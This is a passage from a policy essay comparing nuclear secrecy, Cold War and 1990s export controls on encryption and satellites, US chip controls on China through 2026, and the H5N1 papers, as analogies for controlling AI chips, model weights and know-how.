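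Such a law is awkward to enforce. When a physicist wrote a magazine article about the bomb using public sources, censoring it would confirm that it contained real secrets, and approving it would seem to confirm that it was accurate, so officials settled on "no comment". In 1979, a judge blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who had taken most of his data from encyclopedias, according to a review in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-11*. To stop him, the government had to say how accurate and dangerous his work was.

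Secrecy also hampered American research. Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime science, warned President Truman in September 1945 that the United States couldn't keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. The Manhattan Project had already faced this problem. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work, persuaded him that progress depended on letting the senior scientists talk to each other.

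### Britain's exclusion

Britain had helped to start the American bomb programme. In 1941 its scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, which persuaded Bush to push for a much larger American effort. Britain then wound down its own project and sent scientists to work on the American one. Under the 1946 Act the United States stopped sharing the results with Britain.

Britain set up a new programme, relying partly on what its returning scientists knew, and tested a bomb in October 1952. Congress loosened the Act slightly in 1954. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only with an agreement in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed the US government.

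The exclusion forced Britain, an ally, to spend years repeating work that the United States had already done, and Britain regained access to American designs once it needed them less. British leaders had decided in 1941 to build a bomb, so secrecy didn't create that wish, but it removed the cheaper option of relying on a joint programme.

The United States had security grounds for caution about Britain. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian John Earl Haynes says Britain was Moscow's main source on the Manhattan Project for a couple of years. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging spy at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had arrived with the British team. But by 1946 he had already passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow.

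Cooperation also meant that Britain needed American consent to pass on nuclear technology developed with American data. In 1968 its technology minister, Tony Benn, complained in his diary that Britain was "absolutely tied hand and foot" to the Americans.

### What spies and the Smyth Report gave the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin began a crash programme. Spies helped the programme, as did Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history that the US government published within days of the bombing of Hiroshima.

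The Smyth Report described the physics of chain reactions, the basic methods of making fissile material and the organisation of the project. It omitted implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. Officials allowed publication because they thought other scientists already knew the contents, would soon discover them or didn't need them to build a bomb. Soviet scientists read the report in translation.

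Fuchs supplied much of what the report left out, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote during the war that espionage let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases." But his colleagues rechecked everything because the information might be wrong or planted. They also had to measure the properties of Soviet materials, even the solder, because these materials differed from American ones.

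Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme. Holloway believes stolen secrets cut months or even years from it, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Wellerstein (2015), replying to blog readers in *Why spy?*, says the saving is hard to quantify because Soviet scientists redid the work, and that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into making the fissile material.

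The Soviet timetable supports his second point. Fuchs described the bomb in June 1945, but the reactor that made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb didn't start until June 1948. Soviet scientists therefore had three years to work out the design while they waited for plutonium. Fuchs's description may have saved little time by itself. Knowing which methods of making plutonium worked was probably more useful, because it kept the Soviets from building the wrong factories.

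Uranium was the Soviet bomb programme's worst bottleneck. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where to get enough. Soviet scientists had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany that spring, and Kurchatov reportedly said this saved a year in building the first reactor. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

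The hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison because Soviet scientists had little help from spies with it. Fuchs had reported on an early American idea, but it turned out to be misleading.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| First test of a modern type of hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |

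The Soviet Union took less time to match the American hydrogen bomb than the atomic bomb, although espionage helped it less with the hydrogen bomb. This doesn't show that spying was useless, because by the 1950s the country had recovered from the war and had its own reactors, uranium and experienced scientists. But it suggests that a capable country that knows a weapon is possible and gives it top priority can build one in a few years without stolen designs.

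The main idea behind the American hydrogen bomb was so short that, in Wellerstein's words, it "could be given away on the back of a napkin". The United States still kept its lead for three years. An AI lead that rests on a short idea probably can't last as long. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning models in 130 days. A physicist needed rare materials and a test site to test an idea for a hydrogen bomb, while an AI researcher may need only a few chips and a few days to test a new idea.

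### Whether secrecy caused the arms race

The order of events suggests that the bomb itself was a more important cause of the arms race than American secrecy, although many scientists warned in 1945 that secrecy would lead to a race. Stalin approved the Soviet crash programme in August 1945, a year before the Atomic Energy Act. Holloway thinks Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. He also thinks Stalin would have rejected the Baruch Plan even without its most offensive condition, a control commission in which the Soviet Union had no veto.

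Sharing the science might therefore have done little to calm him while the Americans kept their bombs. Secrecy probably did more harm later, when it left each side guessing about the other's forces, as in the supposed missile gap.

A leak could speed up the race too. In November 1949 an American senator revealed on live television that scientists were working on a weapon a thousand times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The public wanted the United States to stay ahead, and Truman had little choice but to approve the project.

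Wellerstein calls nuclear secrecy "at best a form of 'security theatre'". He thinks treaties, diplomacy and export controls on hard-to-make parts did more to slow the spread of the bomb. Groves would have replied that secrecy only had to make a rival's programme slower and more expensive. Pakistan's bomb gives that reply some support. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, and they gave Pakistan a large head start.

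### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed partly reversing this secrecy in December 1953. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States would share civilian nuclear technology, and a new international agency would oversee its peaceful use. American officials also wanted the program to strengthen alliances against the Soviet Union and create business for American companies.

An international conference in Geneva in 1955 brought Soviet and Western nuclear scientists together after years of almost no contact. Both sides began to disclose fusion power research that they had kept highly secret, and Kurchatov lectured on it in England. Peierls remembered a young Soviet physicist telling an American that Soviet scientists were glad to have orders to be friendly.

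Civilian nuclear power spread from 17 plants in four countries in 1960 to 253 in 22 countries in 1980. Officials could never fully remove the risk of sharing nuclear technology, because it can serve both power stations and weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and they are fairly easy to hide.

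The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, became the main safeguard. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium and check whether any is missing, rather than trying to stop people from learning nuclear physics.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States also shared one kind of military technology with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. This was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. American engineers began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because troops of allied countries had access to American weapons in Europe. Unlocked Soviet weapons were dangerous to Americans too, because a rogue officer might fire one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech, and the US government hoped Soviet leaders would adopt it.

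Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, argues that the complexity of the technology explains why this transfer was possible when later attempts at similar cooperation often failed. The first locks were simple devices, so once Soviet engineers knew the general idea, they could design locks for their own weapons without either side revealing how its warheads worked.

Later locks were built deep into the weapon so that an intruder couldn't easily bypass them. An engineer helping another country install one needs to know that country's warhead design, and may reveal parts of an American design while explaining the work. Some of the necessary skill is also hard to write down. Ding therefore thinks that rivals can share complex safety technology only if their specialists work together for a long time, which requires more trust than giving a speech does.

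Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn. American and Chinese weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories in the 1990s, but the United States didn't share its advanced locks, and the exchanges ended amid accusations of Chinese espionage. American and Russian specialists achieved more in the same decade, when the collapse of the Soviet Union made both governments worry about unguarded nuclear material.

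Even work on guarding civilian nuclear material has suffered since then. NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, says strategic competition has derailed official cooperation between the US and China. Experts from the two countries still met near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

AI safety work varies in the same way, from short warnings, which resemble the first locks, to assistance in fixing a particular model, which resembles the later locks.

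### Scarce material and free copies

Nuclear secrecy had the advantage that knowledge alone was never enough to make a bomb. Every weapon needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a country must repeat the work of producing it for each one. Large mines and factories are hard to hide, and inspectors can weigh what they produce. If someone steals plutonium, the owner has less of it and may notice.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, and even a very large model fits on a single drive. An inspector who found one copy could not know how many others existed.

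Even scarce material was harder to control than officials expected. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, the two natural sources of nuclear fuel, but Soviet prospectors eventually found all the uranium their country needed. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, because developers need many of them and only a few factories make the best ones.

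In June 1945 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a working bomb, but the Soviets still needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to build one. A government that stole a frontier model's weights could start using the model as soon as it had enough computers.

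## Export controls on encryption, satellites and chips

The United States has also tried to keep commercial technologies from its rivals. In the 1990s it limited the strength of the encryption software that companies could sell abroad. In 1999 it began regulating communications satellites as weapons, and since 2022 it has withheld advanced AI chips from China. These controls resemble restrictions on AI more closely than nuclear secrecy does, because private companies want to sell the products and foreign competitors may be able to supply them instead.

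### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

If only one country refuses to sell something to a rival, the rival can buy it from another supplier, and the first country merely loses the sale. Western governments set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to prevent this. Members agreed on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

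Some companies violated export controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The public learned of the sales only in 1987.

Analysts still disagree about how much the Cold War controls achieved. CISSM's *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes limited success and uneven support among the companies and governments involved. The Jamestown Foundation (2023), a Washington think tank, says export controls played a critical role in winning the Cold War. It cites visitors to Russia after 1989 who found a society that looked like America in the early 1950s. But central planning would have held back Soviet consumer industries even without Western controls, so the comparison can't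 show how much the controls contributed.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. The United States therefore often acts alone, or tries to persuade the few countries whose companies could supply the same goods to restrict them too.

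### Encryption

Until the end of 1996, American law classed most encryption software as a munition, like tanks and missiles. From 1992, the government quickly approved exports of mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number used to scramble a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 128-bit key, which Netscape offered to American users of its web browser, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

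Netscape's foreign customers got the version with 40-bit encryption. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, took eight days to break a message encrypted by that version, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations.

Export controls didn't keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it, because researchers had been publishing the methods since the 1970s. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case.

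The rules also treated printed code and code on disk differently. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code. Volunteers in Europe exploited this difference in 1997 by scanning a printed copy of PGP's code and turning it back into a working program.

By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of these products used strong encryption. Other governments were losing interest in controls. Germany endorsed the free use of strong encryption that month, and its economics ministry helped pay for a free alternative to PGP.

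Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the American rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but the State Department told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and later that year she found the licensing system unconstitutional. A panel of the appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, partly because officials had no firm deadline for deciding on applications and applicants could not appeal to a judge.

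The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case therefore left no binding precedent from the appeals court, so an AI developer could use Bernstein's arguments but couldn't count on winning with them.

The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. At the end of 1996, it moved oversight of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In January 2000, it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and let programmers post source code after notifying officials.

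*The End of Export Controls*, a commentary from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says the limits let foreign companies displace American software makers. The limits also damaged trust. The export version of Lotus Notes, an American email and office program, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 24 bits of every 64-bit key, leaving it only 40 to guess. In 1997, Swedish newspaper readers learned that their parliament and tax authority used this version.

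The encryption controls probably worked better against ordinary users than against governments. A foreign ministry could write or buy strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their browser. An intelligence agency that read large amounts of ordinary traffic would have benefited for several years, though no public record shows how much.

The weak export versions outlasted the law that required them, because programmers left the code in place so that newer software would still work with older products. In 2015 researchers showed how to exploit it with an attack called FREAK:

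1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption. An attacker on the same network changes the request so that it asks for the old export version.
2. The website answers with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the old rules allowed for this method.
3. A fault in the browser makes it accept the weak key.
4. The attacker, who has already broken that key, can read and alter everything that follows.

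RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys described above because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every possible key. Sophos' *Anatomy of a LOGJAM* (2015) reported that breaking a 512-bit key by then took about two weeks on a $2,000 laptop, or 12 hours and $100 on rented computers. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack on another method, Diffie–Hellman, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. After a week of computation on one widely used number, they could almost immediately break connections that relied on it.

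The websites vulnerable to the FREAK attack reportedly included those of the White House and the NSA. The export rule, which was meant to let Americans read foreigners' messages, still left Americans exposed 15 years after the government relaxed it.

### Satellites

Failed Chinese rocket launches destroyed American-built satellites in 1995 and 1996. Engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the failures. A congressional committee later concluded that their advice could make Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable. Both cases ended in settlements, for $20 million in 2002 and $32 million in 2003.

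The leak had been of know-how, but Congress restricted the hardware as well. From 15 March 1999, the State Department's munitions list covered all commercial satellites and their specialised parts. A European satellite containing one controlled American part then needed American permission for export, and in practice could not be launched on a Chinese rocket.

Alcatel Space, a French company that later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by building satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them, including Chinasat 6B in 2007 and a satellite for the European operator Eutelsat in 2011. However, the satellites did contain some controlled parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled State Department charges over unlicensed exports, including components used in these satellites, and Thales Alenia stopped offering them.

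China also built its own communications satellites, and launched one for Nigeria in 2007 and another for Venezuela in 2008. The American rules hurt China's launch business, since most Western satellites contained American parts, but the rules didn't stop China from getting satellites or improving its rockets.

American satellite manufacturers lost sales, but people disagree about how many they lost because of the export rules. By one often-quoted industry figure, their share of the commercial market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. By another, it fell from an average of 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent afterwards. The figures count different things, and customers order so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can change the shares. A collapse in telecommunications investment after 2000 and stronger European competitors would have hurt American companies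 even without the rules.

In 2014 the US government moved most commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list, but kept the ban on exporting them to China or launching them there. CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) traces this kind of unintended harm to a system designed when the United States dominated technology. Europe could already build satellites by 1999.

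### Chips since 2022

The chip controls began from a stronger position. On 7 October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced ones. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the rules also cover chips made abroad if their makers used certain American technology. So the United States could restrict what factories in Taiwan made for Chinese customers.

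CNAS (2023) points out that the United States needed Japan and the Netherlands to join its export controls on chipmaking tools, because Japanese and Dutch companies lead in making them. Both countries adopted their own controls in 2023.

Companies designed products to fit within the new limits, as software makers had done with 40-bit keys. Nvidia made the H800, a chip with slower chip-to-chip connections, for sale in China, and DeepSeek used it to train its V3 model. BIS extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023.

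Policy has since both tightened and loosened. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began considering applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Chinese companies also found ways to get American chips without a licence. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought advanced chips after May 2025, when the US government stopped enforcing the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. BIS replied that Chinese-owned companies had needed licences since 2023, wherever they were located.

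Smuggling is probably a larger leak. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of its evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figure.

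Many of those servers are ordinary ones that are legal to sell to China. But some shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which suggests that the servers contained AI chips. Outsiders can't fully check the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, because it also relies on private data.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also legally use advanced chips by renting time on them in other countries. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), put this at up to a quarter of their computing power. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule intended to stop this, which took effect three days later.

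Because BIS had not treated remote use as an export, the new rule controls chip sales rather than rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that link several data centres must add their capacity together.

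Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American-owned customers. The same rule deleted the entry for model weights, which BIS had declined to enforce since 2025.

Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the government acted amid scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. American officials had been investigating the company since 2024 and suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomatic concerns weakened a control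 that officials describe as essential to security.

The rule still has gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### The compute gap

China's largest AI data centres are still far smaller than America's. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, which indicate how much power the buildings can use. Then they used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

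They estimated computing power equal to 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They are 90 percent confident that the true number lies between 36,000 and 141,000. The top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2. The smuggled chips that Nanos and colleagues describe would need about five times as much power as the Horinger buildings can supply, so domestic sites alone are a poor measure of Chinese computing power.

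Chinese factories can't easily close the gap with Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power of the chips it makes will be about 25 times smaller. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, mainly because China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and probably won't make its own before then.

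Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It considers one policy in which the US government lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers, and another in which it strictly enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and cancels H200 licences.

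| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated rental | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The remote-access rule can't produce the 12-to-1 gap by itself. Without stricter enforcement, Rhodium expects a gap of 6 to 1 in 2027. If Chinese companies lost a quarter of their computing power, the gap would grow to 8 to 1. Most of the remaining difference would have to come from stopping smuggling and licensed sales. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent course between the two policies is more likely than either one, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation.

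### Chinese developers and self-reliance

Two Chinese companies already expect delays, according to people familiar with their plans cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could push it into 2027.

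Besides its problems with computing power, Z.ai faced American companies' better defences against distillation, which one source said had already delayed the model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could weaken the chip controls. Blocking it should therefore make those controls more effective.

The shortage also encourages developers to use chips more efficiently. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size. If the methods behind it spread, Chinese developers will need fewer chips for the same result, though American developers could use the methods too.

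Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American ones. CSIS gives an example from the 2000s, when American officials wanted to keep China two generations behind in computer processors but instead spurred it to build its own industry.

If this argument were right, Chinese chip production would grow quickly under strict enforcement but slowly if Chinese companies could rent American chips. By Rhodium's figures, the United States would then have a 5-to-1 advantage in 2030 under either policy, but strict enforcement would give it a 12-to-1 advantage in 2027 instead of 7 to 1. The extra advantage would matter a great deal if recursive self-improvement began in those years, and much less if AI continued to improve gradually.

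Controls on chips also affect Chinese industry differently from controls on chipmaking machines. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they buy more from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. When Huawei's manufacturers can't buy advanced machines, they struggle to meet that demand. The argument that controls push China towards self-reliance is therefore stronger against controls on finished chips than against controls on the machines. However, China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022 and now discourages purchases of American chips, so easier access to those chips might not slow its efforts much.

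*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. It recommends that the government combine narrower restrictions with investment in research.

The controls have clearly cost American companies money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the US government restricted exports of the H20, a chip the company had designed for China. Some of the cost falls on other countries. According to Nanos and colleagues, Southeast Asian data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put related loans on hold. China has retaliated with its own controls, starting in 2023 with gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

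### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams showed how the H5N1 bird flu virus could change to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

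The board wanted health officials and vaccine researchers to get the full papers privately, but the American government could not find a workable way to do this. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September, so many specialists already knew the main finding. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

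The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* was an export and required a licence. He applied under protest and received one in April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

The experiments proved easier to control than the papers because they required money, a secure laboratory and live animals, whereas anyone with a copy of a paper could read it. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of work for 60 days and extended the pause to about a year. The US government stopped funding some similar experiments from 2014 to 2017.

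### Why chips have been easier to hold back

An export control that sometimes fails still limits how many chips a rival has, but a single failure can defeat a control on a file, because the rival can then make as many copies as it likes. Suppose a government stops nine out of ten attempts to send something abroad. A rival that tries to smuggle in 1,000 chips one at a time gets about 100. If 20 people each try to send it the same file, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9²⁰).

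Export controls also work better when there are few suppliers. Satellites are physical objects, but American controls on them were less effective than those on chips because European companies could build satellites too. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, so the United States needed the cooperation of only a few governments and companies to control chip exports.

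Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but only a few developers have the most capable ones. Encryption companies also wanted to export their products, while most leading American AI developers keep their weights to themselves. If a rival steals the weights, chip controls still limit how widely it can use them.

AI know-how is harder to restrict. In the 1990s, activists mocked the export rules by printing an encryption program on T-shirts, and the five researchers' method might also be short enough to print on a T-shirt.

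| What a government controls | Whether rivals get it anyway | Cost to the controlling country | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with long keys | Yes, from published methods and foreign suppliers | Lost software sales | Weak code that endangered Americans in 2015 |
| Satellites and their parts | Mostly, from Europe and their own industry | Lost sales, though the amount is disputed | European designs that avoided American parts |
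| Advanced AI chips | Partly, through smuggling, rental and weaker domestic chips | Lost Chinese sales | Chinese retaliation and possibly faster self-reliance |
| Bird flu papers | Yes, after a delay of months | Slower access for health researchers | Dispute over whether a manuscript is an export |
| Model weights | Not while developers guard them; immediately once published | Lost foreign customers if the control also covers online use | More reason to steal them |
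| AI know-how | Usually within months, except perhaps practical experience | Fewer foreign ideas and researchers | Retaliation, and less exchange on safety |
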